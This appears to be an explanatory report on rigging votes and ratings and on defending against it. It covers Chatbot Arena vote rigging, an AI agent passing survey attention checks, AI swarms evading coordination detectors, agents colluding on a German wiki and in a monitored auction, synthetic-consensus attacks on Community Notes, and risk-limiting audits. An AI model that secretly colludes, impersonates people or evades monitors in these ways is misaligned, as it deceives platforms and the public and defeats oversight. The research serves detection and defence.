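*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to raise a target model's rank with fewer votes. The ratings depend on one another, so a vote between two other models can also help the target. If the target has often beaten model B, a new win for B makes the target's record look more impressive. By voting on every pair that came up, an attacker could improve the target's rank with only hundreds of votes. With 20,000 votes, the target rose about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only on pairs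 that included it.

Min and colleagues tested three defences. Suspending users who cast the same kind of vote many times in a row removed 80% of the gain from the simplest attack. A statistical test that compared each user's votes with normal voting caught some attackers, but a modest change to one attack cut its detection rate to 20% and preserved most of its gain.

The remaining defence discarded votes that contradicted the models' past records. At its strictest setting, it reduced the two most effective attacks' gain from about ten places to six or seven. It would also discard honest votes. If one model wins 75% of its contests against another, the filter would throw out the other 25%, and the weaker model could hardly improve its rating against that opponent.

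*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* puts more weight on cost. It estimates that attacking a site without defences would cost about $440, nearly all of it for building the software that recognises the model. If the site refused repeated questions, each attempt would cost about $2.20, or roughly $450,000 for the 206,000 attempts above. The paper acknowledges that this defence works less well against an attacker whose model is easy to recognise, and that nobody can stop a rich attacker who hires enough people to vote.

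Chatbot Arena already had bot protection and limits on use, and it was adding logins. It told the researchers that it knew of no attempts to rig the ranking. This is weak evidence that none had occurred, because some of the tests were poor at detecting simulated attackers.

### AI respondents in surveys

Online surveys are harder to monitor in one respect, because a researcher may see each respondent only once and so have no history of shared targets to search.

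Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that answers surveys while keeping a consistent identity. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (PNAS, 2025), he reports that it passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks, which surveys use to catch careless or automated respondents. He also calculated that adding between 10 and 52 AI responses would have reversed the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 US election.

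The numbers are small because the polls are close. In a poll of 1,500 people with a one-point lead, the leader is ahead by 15 people, so 16 false responses reverse the result. They change each candidate's share by about half a point. Under the earlier formula, a pollster would need about 62,000 respondents to detect a shift that small, even if they already knew the true result.

This makes the total almost useless as a warning. A company that runs a survey panel has more evidence because it sees the same accounts in many surveys and can compare their devices, payment details and timing. A researcher who receives a single file of answers normally can't make these comparisons. Westwood's calculation shows how easily a close poll can be skewed, but it doesn't estimate how many AI respondents real surveys contain.

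### The argument about AI swarms

StarScout and similar tools detect accounts that are too alike to be independent. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that AI agents will weaken this kind of detection. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of agents that have lasting identities and memories and pursue a common goal while varying what they write. By their definition, the agents also adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. Such accounts could coordinate without repeating a slogan or posting on the same schedule.

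They aim to make campaigns more expensive and more likely to be discovered, and don't expect any detector to solve the problem. They propose that platforms monitor traffic continuously and submit to public audits, because fake accounts can inflate the activity figures that earn a platform money. They also warn that governments could abuse such rules, and that real grassroots movements often act in sudden bursts too.

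It is unclear how close this threat is. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) write in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that there is no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running large-scale influence campaigns. They expect people and AI to run campaigns together first, with people supplying local knowledge and judgement. One state-backed campaign already produced more articles after it adopted AI, and a survey experiment found no loss of credibility.

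During Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout, according to the 2025 article on swarms. The article attributes this partly to the limits of human labour, which AI could remove. That is possible, but posts that take less work to produce won't necessarily reach more people.

### Testing detectors on AI-written campaigns

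Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested part of the argument. They added groups of 5, 10 or 20 fake channels to their real Telegram data, without posting anything on Telegram. For each channel, an AI model wrote ten ordinary posts a day and up to four that pushed an invented story.

The table shows how well five detectors separated the fake channels from the real ones. The measure, called AUC, is the chance that a detector rates a random fake channel as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

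| What the detector compares | Campaign shows the pattern | Pattern missing or weak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identical text | 1.00 | 0.36–0.53 |
| Shared links | 1.00 | About 0.5 |
| Timing | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar words | 0.86–0.93 | 0.63–0.81 |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 | 0.87–0.94 |

The older methods failed once the campaign stopped showing the pattern they measure. Comparing the meaning of what the channels wrote worked much better, even when half wrote in Russian and half in English, because they were still promoting the same story.

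This detector had trouble only with quiet campaigns that pushed a vague story once a day. Its AUC on these was 0.87 or 0.94, but on average at most one of the ten channels it ranked most suspicious was fake. Real channels outnumbered fakes by almost 20 to 1, and some real channels resembled each other more closely than the fakes did. To catch 80% of the fake channels in the hardest campaign, the detector had to flag 16.6% of the real ones. With ten fake channels and 195 real ones, that means eight correct flags and about 32 false ones.

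The false alarm rates also differed between groups. The detector flagged 27% of the channels aligned with Iran, 2% of the Palestinian and Arab ones and none of the Israeli ones. When used during the war, the detector that compared words flagged 62.5% of the Israeli channels and 8% of the Palestinian and Arab ones. There were only eight Israeli channels, so the exact percentages mean little. But a platform that acted on either detector's flags would have silenced one side more than the other, and which side would have depended on the detector it chose.

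### When ordinary users write with AI

The researchers also put fake channels into a simulated version of Telegram, where AI agents played 100 of the ordinary channels. Every detector failed in this test. The one that compared meaning scored about 0.6, though it had been perfect against the same kind of campaign in the real data. The simulated channels all ran on one model and, by the detector's measure, were about 40 times as similar to each other as the real ones, so the ordinary channels looked coordinated too.

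Real users have different opinions and use different AI models, so this exaggerates the problem. But it suggests detection will get harder as more honest people write with AI.

When ordinary agents in the simulation could read the campaign's posts, some began repeating its story in their own words, and the detector then flagged many of them. A monitor based only on content can't easily distinguish a campaign's members from the people they have persuaded.

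### Coordination without a controller

In 2026, thousands of AI agents coordinated on a small German wiki without anyone asking them to. The agents, which identified themselves as OpenAI models, were working on timed research tasks and discovered that they could edit the wiki. Over about six weeks they posted roughly 18,000 times under more than 3,700 names, mostly to pass each other answers and advice. The wiki's volunteer moderator noticed the spam and spent weeks deleting it.

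The agents' posts offer a rare chance to test detection methods on agents known to have cooperated, although these agents weren't trying to influence the public. In *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, Murtuza (2026) first counted how many pairs of edits to the same page within 24 hours came from different agents, and compared that count with the counts after randomly shuffling the agents' names. The result looked like strong evidence of coordination (p = 0.0005).

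It was a mistake, because the program had thrown out pairs by the same agent before the test began. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs therefore came from different agents, and no shuffle could produce a higher number. After Murtuza corrected this, the result reversed, with pairs from different agents slightly less common than chance would predict, because agents often made several edits in a row.

Yet anyone who read the agents' posts could see that they were cooperating. This is one of the clearest known cases of coordination between AI agents, and timing data alone would not have revealed it. Murtuza's first search for messages between agents used general words such as "send" and "reply" and found 33. After reading a sample of posts, he added the agents' own vocabulary, such as "relay" and "cohort", and found 4,320, nearly a third of all the edits he analysed.

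The agents also chose similar names and page layouts. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) shows that simple copying is enough to explain most of this similarity, without a common plan. Each agent ran for about an hour, remembered nothing afterwards and imitated what it found on the wiki. Agents with matching habits on a voting site might therefore have one controller, or might have picked up the habits from one another.

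### Traces that are harder to remove

Agents that run on the same model may be detectable because they write alike, as the AI players' similar descriptions in Chen and colleagues' game suggest. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) found that text from AI agents on a social network became easier to detect over time, apparently because the agents reinforced each other's style. However, honest people who use the same model produce text with some of the same features, and a controller can use several models to make the agents' writing less alike.

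Secretly cooperating AI agents were harder to detect when they used different models, even for a monitor that could read their internal states. *Beyond the Transcript* (2026) tested such a monitor on AI bidders in a simulated auction. Its AUC was 0.993 when all the bidders used the same model and 0.854 when they used different ones. A website usually cannot use this method because it has no access to the internals of a visitor's AI agent.

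Coordinated accounts can hide a shared writing style more easily than a shared goal, because they all have to vote for the same candidate or product to change its total. They also need devices, internet connections and usually some way to pay for them, and the platform may be able to link the accounts through these even when their posts have nothing in common. A controller can avoid attention by using each account less, but then needs more accounts or has to accept a smaller effect.

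That trade-off protects large totals much better than small ones. In Fujisaki and Yang's simulation, a malicious reviewer needed only two ratings to distort a site without honest reviews. Two ratings give a monitor no lockstep activity, bursts or repeated text to detect.

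## Aggregation rules that limit what a few accounts can do

A site can remove false votes only after detecting them. It can also choose an aggregation rule that reduces their effect even when they go undetected.

In a plain count, each account adds one vote no matter who controls it, so someone with 50 accounts can add 50 votes. Requiring a large majority makes it harder to promote an item but easier to suppress one. Birdwatch, a fact-checking programme that Twitter launched in 2021, used this kind of rule at first. Volunteers wrote short notes on misleading posts and rated each other's notes, and a note qualified if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful" (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, *Birdwatch*, 2022). If 20 people had rated a note and all found it helpful, four hostile accounts could have pushed it below that threshold, since 20 out of 24 is 83%.

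Community Notes on X (formerly Birdwatch on Twitter) uses a bridging rule, which rewards agreement between people who usually disagree. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta has adopted the same core method.

### How Community Notes scores a note

Raters mark a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The algorithm then looks for numbers that predict these ratings as well as possible:

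predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

- μ is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful.
- i_u is the leniency of rater u, compared with other raters.
- i_n, the note's intercept, is the helpfulness of note n that the other terms don't explain.
- f_u and f_n, the factors, are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, each a single number that can be positive or negative.

The model predicts a favourable rating when the rater and the note lean the same way, making f_u·f_n positive, and an unfavourable one when they lean in opposite directions. The algorithm infers the factors from who agrees with whom, without anyone labelling raters or notes as left-wing or right-wing. On X, the factors usually correspond to political orientation.

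A note appears publicly only if its intercept i_n reaches about 0.40. Support that the factors can explain doesn't count towards this threshold. To make sure the factors explain as much as they can, the algorithm minimises the prediction errors plus a penalty on large values:

errors² + 0.15 × (μ² + i_u² + i_n²) + 0.03 × (f_u² + f_n²)

The algorithm penalizes intercepts five times as heavily as factors, so it uses a high intercept to explain a rating only when the factors can't explain it.

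For example, suppose that 100 people rate a note, and that each has a factor of 0.5 (one side) or −0.5 (the other side). Let μ and every i_u be 0.17, the typical value that Selvam and colleagues use. Each helpful rating then leaves 1 − 0.17 − 0.17 = 0.66 for the note's intercept and the factors to explain. Holding the raters' values fixed and applying the penalties once per rating gives these results:

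| Who rated the note | Helpful ratings | f_n | i_n | Reaches 0.40? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 from one side | 100% | 0.69 | 0.28 | No |
| 50 from each side, all in favour | 100% | 0 | 0.57 | Yes |
| 50 from each side, split by side | 50% | 0.89 | 0.14 | No |

In the first row, the factor term contributes 0.5 × 0.69 = 0.34 to each predicted rating, more than the intercept's 0.28. The intercept would stay below 0.3 even with thousands more supporters at the same position. With equal penalties of 0.03, the intercept would have been about 0.52, so the heavier penalty on intercepts keeps this one-sided note from reaching the threshold. The old 84% rule would have accepted the notes in the first two rows.

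Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, found that this method also chose better notes. In a survey experiment, people who saw notes chosen by this kind of algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. The reduction was 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. Republicans in particular found the algorithm's notes more helpful than those chosen by the baseline rules.

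A bridging rule would not suit every collective signal. In an election, it would let a minority block a candidate whom most people wanted.

### Biased and coordinated raters

It is hard to measure how often the algorithm misjudges real notes because nobody knows how helpful they truly are. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead simulated notes and raters with known qualities and ran the resulting ratings through X's open-source code. Most of their datasets had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings, distributed as unevenly as real ratings.

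The algorithm made many mistakes even when every rater was honest. It usually left more than 40% of the helpful notes unpublished, and more than 80% when raters differed greatly in leniency. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of those it published were not helpful enough to qualify. Too few ratings seem to be a large part of the problem. In a smaller test where every rater rated every note, the algorithm missed only 1.3% of the helpful notes.

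Truong and colleagues then added raters who deliberately marked down helpful notes. When these raters made up about 20% of all raters and targeted only notes that leaned one way, the algorithm suppressed every targeted note that deserved publication. The share of targeted notes that it published fell from around 20% to around 1%. It treated notes that leaned the other way much as before.

That 20% figure applies when the honest raters are not polarised and don't favour notes from either side. When they were polarised or chose notes by political leaning, a coordinated group making up as little as 5% of raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

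Community Notes has a filter meant to exclude such raters, which drops people whose ratings match notes' final verdicts less than about two-thirds of the time. In the simulations, the filter worked well while bad raters were few. But raters who marked down all helpful notes, without coordinating, overwhelmed it once they made up about 12% of all raters. By then they were changing the verdicts, so their ratings looked accurate.

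A sudden drop in the number of published notes from one side could reveal a coordinated campaign. To notice the drop, a monitor would have to know which side each note belonged to, and the algorithm's estimates of this become less accurate during an attack.

X's data from June 2025 included 1.15 million raters, so 5% would be about 58,000 accounts and 20% about 230,000. Suppressing one side's notes everywhere would therefore take a very large operation. Far fewer accounts could suppress a single note, because they need to outweigh only the other accounts that rate it.

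People have openly tried to coordinate ratings. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the operator of a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers asked them to rate a note "not helpful". The note had earned helpful status about three hours after someone proposed it, and lost that status after about a day. The subscribers may have caused the change, but other people's honest ratings could also have done so. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre, found at least 20 other such appeals from this channel and another.

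### Faking agreement between opponents

Coordinated accounts can create the appearance of agreement between parties, which ordinary supporters of one party can't easily do. The algorithm infers a person's viewpoint from past ratings, and whoever controls an account chooses its ratings. In the general form of the attack, the controller makes accounts appear to hold opposing views, then has them support the same note. Selvam and colleagues call the result "synthetic consensus".

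The study used X's public Community Notes data up to January 2025, which contained 126.9 million ratings of 1.85 million notes. Only 7.9% of the notes had helpful status. In a simulation, 100 added accounts appeared at positions across much of the political range. The researchers then calculated how many extra ratings each note less than two weeks old would need to reach the threshold.

| Note's intercept before the attack | Share that fewer than ten ratings could lift to the threshold |
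| --- | --- |
| Below −0.05 | 0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5–1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lowest half) | 7.0–10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all below the threshold) | 27.2–31.6% |

The lower figure in each range assumes that the accounts can reach only the positions they reached in the simulation, while the higher figure assumes they can reach the full range of real users' positions.

A small group could therefore change the status of many notes near the threshold, but not of notes that raters had clearly rejected. Promoting a borderline note may do little harm, since some of these notes are good and only lack ratings. But a small group could also push a published note below the threshold, hiding information that people on both sides had found useful.

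The analysis also found that, in rare cases, rating a note "not helpful" raises its intercept. For fixed raters, the algorithm in effect fits a straight line through the ratings, and one extreme point can tilt the line so that it crosses the centre at a higher value. A person who casts such a vote honestly would have no way of knowing that it had helped the note.

Selvam and colleagues estimated that the attack would cost $30.50 per note. Ten accounts would each need a phone number at about $3 a month, and casting ten ratings would cost about 50 cents. The estimate applies only to the core algorithm, without X's other safeguards. It also doesn't include the effect of later ratings, after a note appears and many more people see it and may vote it down again.

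### What X changed

X added a safeguard before the study came out. It scores a note a second time, using only ratings that X had asked contributors for, for example through a notification. If the two scores differ too much, the note doesn't appear.

A controller can choose which notes its accounts rate, but not which accounts X asks. If X asked a random 1% of contributors about each note, the controller would need about 100 times as many accounts to get the same number of ratings counted, raising the cost from about $30 to about $3,000 per note. The 1% is an example from the paper, and the real increase would depend on how many people X asks and how they respond. X could also hold back an honest note if only a few of the people it asked have rated it, because their score could differ from the full score by chance.

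X already had several other defences against coordinated accounts. It looks for groups that keep rating the same notes, and it recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. Both make it riskier for an attacker to reuse accounts. X also requires at least four helpful ratings from each side, but this adds little protection here because the fake accounts appear to be on both sides.

Selvam and colleagues considered stronger measures, such as a higher threshold or more required ratings. These would also delay good notes, and Truong and colleagues cite research that found published notes already took an average of 26 hours to appear. Four of the seven researchers behind the July 2026 study work on Community Notes. This explains how X could act on the findings quickly, but it also gives those researchers a reason to present the remedy favourably. X publishes its code and rating data,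 so outsiders can check the weakness and the fix.

### AI agents that take part openly

Some automated accounts operate openly. In July 2025, X began letting developers submit AI-written Community Notes. These AI writers "must earn the ability to write notes" and can lose it, according to BetaNews' *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts*.

In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) describes running an agent that watches for requests for notes on posts about US elections and searches for evidence. Several AI models then sort the requests, draft the notes and check one another's work. DiResta approves each note before submission, and human contributors rate it like any other. The agent can suggest a note but has no vote on whether people see it. On r/changemyview, by contrast, the Zurich researchers' agents posed as people, so users could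 not take into account that they were automated.

The human raters do catch errors. Columbia Journalism Review found AI-written notes that described Donald Trump as a private citizen or gave 2021 as the end of his presidency, and the raters kept those notes from appearing.

These rules also reject accurate notes. DiResta describes a false claim that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press, the governor and law enforcement disputed it, and people and AI writers submitted corrections, but none got enough support from both sides. Requiring that support stops one faction from publishing a misleading note, but it also lets one faction block an accurate one without using fake accounts.

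Indicator reports that just eight AI writers wrote 50.3% of the programme's notes visible in the first three weeks of May 2026. It describes their operators as hobbyists and researchers, whereas DiResta wrote in October that X itself runs the six that dominate. *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author* explains that outsiders can make such counts because X's public data identify accounts that joined as AI writers. The counts miss bots that work outside the official system, such as one that Columbia Journalism Review says has written more than 50,000 notes in a year.

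If a few operators write half of the visible notes, they have a lot of influence over which posts get corrected, because raters can only approve or reject notes that someone has written. This influence is at least visible, so users and researchers can argue about it.

X lets AI writers submit notes officially, but Selvam and colleagues found that no programme of this kind has an official way for AI to submit ratings. An AI agent could still covertly operate an ordinary rater's account, and the rule would treat its ratings as a person's.

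### Deciding who gets a vote

A site without a history of ratings can't infer which users usually disagree with each other, so it can't use a bridging rule at first. Other rules limit who can vote, how much each vote counts or what voters see.

| Rule | What it requires | Whom it puts at a disadvantage | What it does not stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on new accounts | Waiting, and often a phone number | Newcomers, and people without an accepted phone | Accounts prepared in advance |
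| Weighting by record | Past votes that the site can score | People whose judgement differs from the consensus | Accounts that earn a good record first |
| Totals hidden until a person votes | Voting before seeing the result | People who only want to read the result | The direct effect of false votes |
| Proof of personhood | An identity document, a biometric scan or a meeting | People without papers, or who need anonymity | Real people who hand over their accounts |

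Community Notes requires raters to have an account at least six months old and a phone number from a trusted carrier. The age limit delays someone who starts creating accounts today but hardly affects someone who already has older ones. It would have been useless to Digg in its first two months, when every account was new.

Without a limit like this, new accounts could have too much influence. Until the algorithm has enough ratings from a new rater, it assigns them a viewpoint near zero. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that this makes the new rater look like one of the neutral raters whose ratings affect a note's score most.

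### Weighting people by their record

The filter that Truong and colleagues tested is a simple way to weight raters by their record, with each rater counting fully or not at all. According to *Contributor helpfulness scores*, an older Community Notes guide, raters need at least ten ratings and a score of at least 0.66, which roughly means agreeing with the final verdict two-thirds of the time. Only ratings made before the verdict count towards the score, so nobody can build a good record by copying known results. In 2022, the filters for raters and note authors removed about half of all raters.

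Goyal and colleagues propose a gradual version. They add one number per rater, ρ_u, to the model:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + ρ_u × i_n + f_u·f_n

A rater whose judgements closely follow note quality, after allowing for leniency and politics, gets a high ρ_u and more influence on i_n. A rater who votes only by party, or at random, gets a low ρ_u. X's current model in effect sets ρ_u to 1 for everyone.

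The new model was tested on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election. It needed 26–40% fewer ratings than the current model to reach the same accuracy, although each model's accuracy was measured against its own later estimates. In simulated attacks, groups of 10 to 80 raters from one side marked down the other side's best notes. The average squared change in these notes' scores was 8–39% smaller under the new model than under the current one, so the scores typically moved about 4–22% less.

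That is useful but modest, partly because the weights don't vary much. A rater at the first percentile of weight still counts 0.48 times as much as under the current model, so someone whose accounts all had that weight could compensate by using about twice as many. The attackers in this test also openly belonged to one side, so the results don't show how well the method would resist accounts that fake agreement between opponents.

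Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that an account could earn a good record with honest ratings and then misuse it on a few notes. Their model starts new raters at a weight of 1. Starting them at zero would offer more protection, but notes would take longer to get enough support. Weighting could also penalize a specialist who spots an error that most people miss. She would get credit only if others eventually came round to her view.

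### Hiding totals until people vote

In the herding experiments, planted votes swayed people through the displayed total. A site can prevent this by hiding the total until a person has voted, which doesn't require voters to prove anything about themselves or the site to keep a record of their past votes.

The false votes still count. If 1,000 honest people split evenly and a controller adds 50 votes for one side, that side gets 550 of 1,050 votes, or 52.4%, whether or not anyone saw the total beforehand. A site that sorts items by votes also reveals much of the information about the totals through the order. Some people will also vote carelessly just to see the result, which adds noise.

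Hiding totals therefore suits polls and new reviews, where people can judge an item for themselves. It makes less sense for travellers choosing a hotel, because they need to see the rating before they have an opinion of their own.

### One account per person

Proof of personhood checks that each account belongs to a different person. It addresses the main weakness of a plain count, because a controller can no longer create 50 accounts alone. A phone number is a weak substitute, since one person can buy ten for about $30 a month.

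A stronger check, such as a passport or an eye scan, puts a greater burden on honest users. Some people have no valid documents. Others, such as government critics or employees reviewing their own company, may not want any organisation to hold a link between their identity and their account. A site can keep the two separate, for example by having an outside body confirm only that the person is real and has not registered before, but users then have to trust that body.

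Even a perfect check establishes only that a real person obtained the account, not who decides how it votes. A person can pass the check, log in and let an AI agent use the browser from then on, or sell access to somebody who runs agents on hundreds of such accounts. In both cases, each account would still be listed on the site as belonging to one verified human.

Requiring a face scan before every vote would make it less convenient to let an agent vote, but an account's owner could still scan her face and press whichever button the agent recommended. The repeated scans would also burden honest voters. A site could ban agents, but it would have trouble enforcing the ban, and some people may have good reasons to use an agent, such as a disability that makes the site hard to operate.

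Proof of personhood still makes large campaigns harder, because a controller who wants 1,000 votes has to recruit 1,000 people, any of whom might expose the campaign. It doesn't help when people delegate their votes independently. If 1,000 verified users each ask an agent built on the same AI model to vote for them, their votes may resemble one another as closely as the eight agents' descriptions did in the tangram game. The total would then reflect far fewer than 1,000 separate judgements, even though every account would belong to a real person and no one would have coordinated them.

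## Audits that check a result against independent records

A good aggregation rule doesn't help if a site or an intruder publishes a result that the rule did not produce. To catch that, somebody has to compare the result with an independent record of the original inputs, one that people able to alter the result could not also alter. Paper ballots are the best-known example, and election researchers have worked out how many an auditor needs to read.

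### Software independence

Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*, call a voting system software independent if an undetected fault in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome. The definition allows the software to be faulty, and even the first reported result to be wrong, as long as evidence of the error exists outside the software.

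Paperless touchscreen machines fail this test. They keep votes only in memory, so if their software is altered, there is no separate record to check the total against. Adler (2022) reports in *No Simple Answers* that in 2006, 42.4% of American voters lived in counties that relied entirely on machines that store votes electronically, and that the expected figure for 2022 was 8%. The latest federal guidelines for voting machines, which are voluntary, require software independence for certification.

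Appel, DeMillo and Stark (2020), in *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters*, object that the definition doesn't specify who detects the error or whether that person can prove it. They propose two further requirements. A system is contestable if a wrong outcome caused by software always produces public evidence that something is wrong. It is defensible if officials can produce public evidence that a correct outcome is correct. They conclude that ballot-marking devices are not contestable, because a voter who finds a misprint can't prove it to anyone else.

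### A risk-limiting audit, step by step

A risk-limiting audit checks a random sample of paper ballots and keeps going until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will stop short of a full hand count when the reported winner actually lost. With a 5% limit, the audit has at least a 95% chance of correcting a wrong outcome, as long as the paper ballots are accurate. The chance that the final winner is wrong, which people sometimes confuse with the risk limit, is usually lower because most reported winners are correct to begin with and the audit can't overturn a correct result unless the paper or the hand count is wrong.

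In *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, Lindeman and Stark (2012) describe the procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Officials confirm that nobody has added, removed or altered ballots since the election. Without good evidence of this, Lindeman and Stark warn, the audit "might be mere theater".
2. They write a manifest, a list of every box of ballots and the number in each.
3. They choose ballots at random. Colorado rolls ten-sided dice in public and feeds the digits into a published formula, so anyone can check which ballots the auditors should pull.
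4. People read the chosen ballots by eye and update a running score.
5. If the score gets high enough, the audit stops. If not, they draw more ballots, and if necessary they count them all. The full hand count then replaces the reported result.

In BRAVO, a widely used version for two candidates, the score starts at 1. If the reported winner's share is s, each ballot for the winner multiplies the score by 2s, and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 2(1 − s). The score measures how much more likely the sample would be if the reported shares were right than if the election were a tie. At a 5% risk limit, the audit stops when the score reaches 1/0.05 = 20.

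For example, if the winner reportedly got 55%, a ballot for her multiplies the score by 1.1 and a ballot for her opponent multiplies it by 0.9. In a tied election, both kinds turn up equally often, and each pair lowers the score slightly (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99). A chance run of ballots for the reported winner could still raise the score to 20, but the probability of that is at most 5%.

The expected sample follows from the same multiplication. If the margin is m, the two multipliers are 1 + m and 1 − m. When the reported shares are right, the logarithm of the score grows by about m²/2 per ballot on average, and it has to reach ln(1/α), where α is the risk limit. So

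expected sample ≈ 2 × ln(1/α) / m²

At a 5% risk limit this is about 6/m², which gives 600 ballots for a 10-point margin and 60,000 for a 1-point margin.

The formula gives results close to those in the original paper. *ClipAudit* (2017) reports that for a 20-point margin and a 10% risk limit, the formula gives 115 ballots, while the table in the BRAVO paper gives an average of 119. This small gap is expected because the last ballot usually takes the score slightly past its target. In *BRAVO*, Lindeman, Stark and Yates (2012) applied their method to 255 state presidential contests between 1992 and 2008 and found a median expected sample of 307 ballots per state.

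For a winner with 52% of the vote and a 10% risk limit, Lindeman and Stark's introductory article gives a figure of 3,860 ballots, while the formula gives about 2,900. The article's figure is higher because it allows for the winner's true share being one point lower than reported, which would reduce the margin from 4 points to 2. This allowance makes an unnecessary full count less likely but requires about a third more ballots.

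These sample sizes are averages, and many audits need more ballots. In *Bernoulli Ballot Polling*, Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues (2018) estimate that a first sample of the expected size is enough only slightly more than half the time. For a 90% chance of finishing in one round, officials should draw two to four times as many ballots.

In a large contest, the number of ballots auditors need to check hardly depends on the number of voters. Lindeman and Stark calculate that checking about 97 of the 13.7 million ballots could have confirmed Barack Obama's 2008 victory in California at a 10% risk limit. But in a contest with 100,000 ballots and a 1-point margin, Ottoboni and colleagues found that auditors would have to sample 62% of the ballots for a 90% chance of finishing in one round, so a full count would be about as practical.

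Real shifts of opinion can make a statistical monitor unreliable, but they don't affect an audit, because the auditor compares the result with the ballots that produced it.

### Why comparing individual ballots takes far fewer

Auditors need to check far fewer ballots if the machine reports how it read each one. They pull a random ballot, read it, and see whether the machine's record matches.

| Margin | Sampling votes only | Comparing each ballot with its record |
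| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 points | 150 | 35 |
| 10 points | 600 | 70 |
| 5 points | 2,400 | 140 |
| 1 point | 60,000 | 700 |

The figures assume a 5% risk limit and accurate records. The last column is 7 divided by the margin, a rule of thumb from Appel and colleagues.

A ballot-polling audit checks whether a random sample of paper ballots supports the reported winner. In a close contest, nearly half of the ballots favour the loser even when the result is right, so auditors need a large sample to confirm it. A ballot-comparison audit checks each sampled ballot against the machine's record of that ballot. Only mismatches count against the result, and an accurate machine produces very few, so auditors can use a smaller sample.

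An outcome can be wrong only if many records don't match their ballots. If the reported winner leads by 10 points but really lost, the records must overstate her lead by at least 10% of the ballots. One wrong record can shift the lead by at most two votes, so at least 5% of the records must be wrong. The chance that 59 random ballots would all match is then at most 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. For a margin m, written as a fraction, the same reasoning gives a sample of about 6/m ballots, and the rule used in practice is slightly more cautious. Under Lindeman and Stark's rule for a 10% risk limit, one ballot that the machine credited to the winner but the voter marked for the loser adds 70 ballots to the sample at a 10-point margin.

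For this method, auditors need a record of every ballot and a way to match each record to its paper ballot. In 2012, no federally certified American voting system reported such records. Publishing complete records can also threaten secrecy, because a voter can make a long ballot recognisable by voting in an unusual pattern. Benaloh and Jones (2011), in *SOBA*, propose publishing the records separately for each contest and concealing which record belongs to which ballot. Anyone can then add up the votes, and observers can watch auditors compare randomly chosen ballots with their records.

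Stark (2023) describes a way to check far fewer ballot cards when machines report only batch totals. Officials checked more than 231,000 cards in Georgia's 2022 audit. Stark estimates that his method would have needed about 1,300.

### When the paper was wrong from the start

An audit can show that officials counted the paper correctly. It can't show that the paper contains what voters chose.

Adler describes two ways a dishonest ballot marking device could alter a vote. It could print the right name with a barcode for another candidate. Auditors read the text, so they would very probably correct the outcome. Or it could print the wrong name with a matching barcode. Every ballot would then agree with its record, so only voters could catch the change. In the Ann Arbor experiment, few voters did so without prompting.

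In Northampton County, the ballot text was wrong and the barcode was right, so an audit that relied on the text would have contradicted a correct count. It therefore matters which part of the ballot the law treats as the vote. *They may look and look, yet not see* (Stark and Xie, 2019) reports that in Georgia the barcode was the official record for counts and recounts. Auditors there read the text, but their findings could not legally change the outcome.

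### Testing machines while people vote

Election workers test machines before voting starts, but malicious software could check the date and work correctly until election day. It could also wait for a "secret knock", an odd sequence of inputs that an accomplice enters at the polling place.

*On the security of ballot marking devices* (Wallach, 2019) proposes testing the machines during voting. An auditor enters votes from a script on a machine that voters are using, compares the printout with the script, and keeps that ballot out of the ballot box. Observers can watch the whole test because it involves nobody's real vote, so a mismatch is much stronger evidence than a voter's complaint.

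If the software alters a random fraction p of ballots, the chance that at least one of n tests catches it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When p is 1%, 300 tests give a 95% chance of detection and about 460 give 99%. The number of tests needed doesn't depend on how many people vote. In Harris County, Texas, where 1.2 million people voted in 2018, Wallach estimates that 52 teams of two could carry out about 500 tests during early voting and on election day.

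But altering 1% of ballots moves the margin by two points, and some contests are closer than that. To reverse a half-point margin, the software would need to alter only 0.25% of ballots, and auditors would need about 1,200 tests for a 95% chance of catching it.

Stark and Xie object that malicious software would target certain ballots rather than choose them at random. It could alter only the votes of people who take a long time, use large print or listen to the ballot through headphones, because auditors might rarely imitate them. Testers can't try every possible voting session. Counting different choices, speeds and settings, Stark and Xie put the number at more than 6 million for a very simple ballot and about 3 × 10⁴⁸ for a realistic one.

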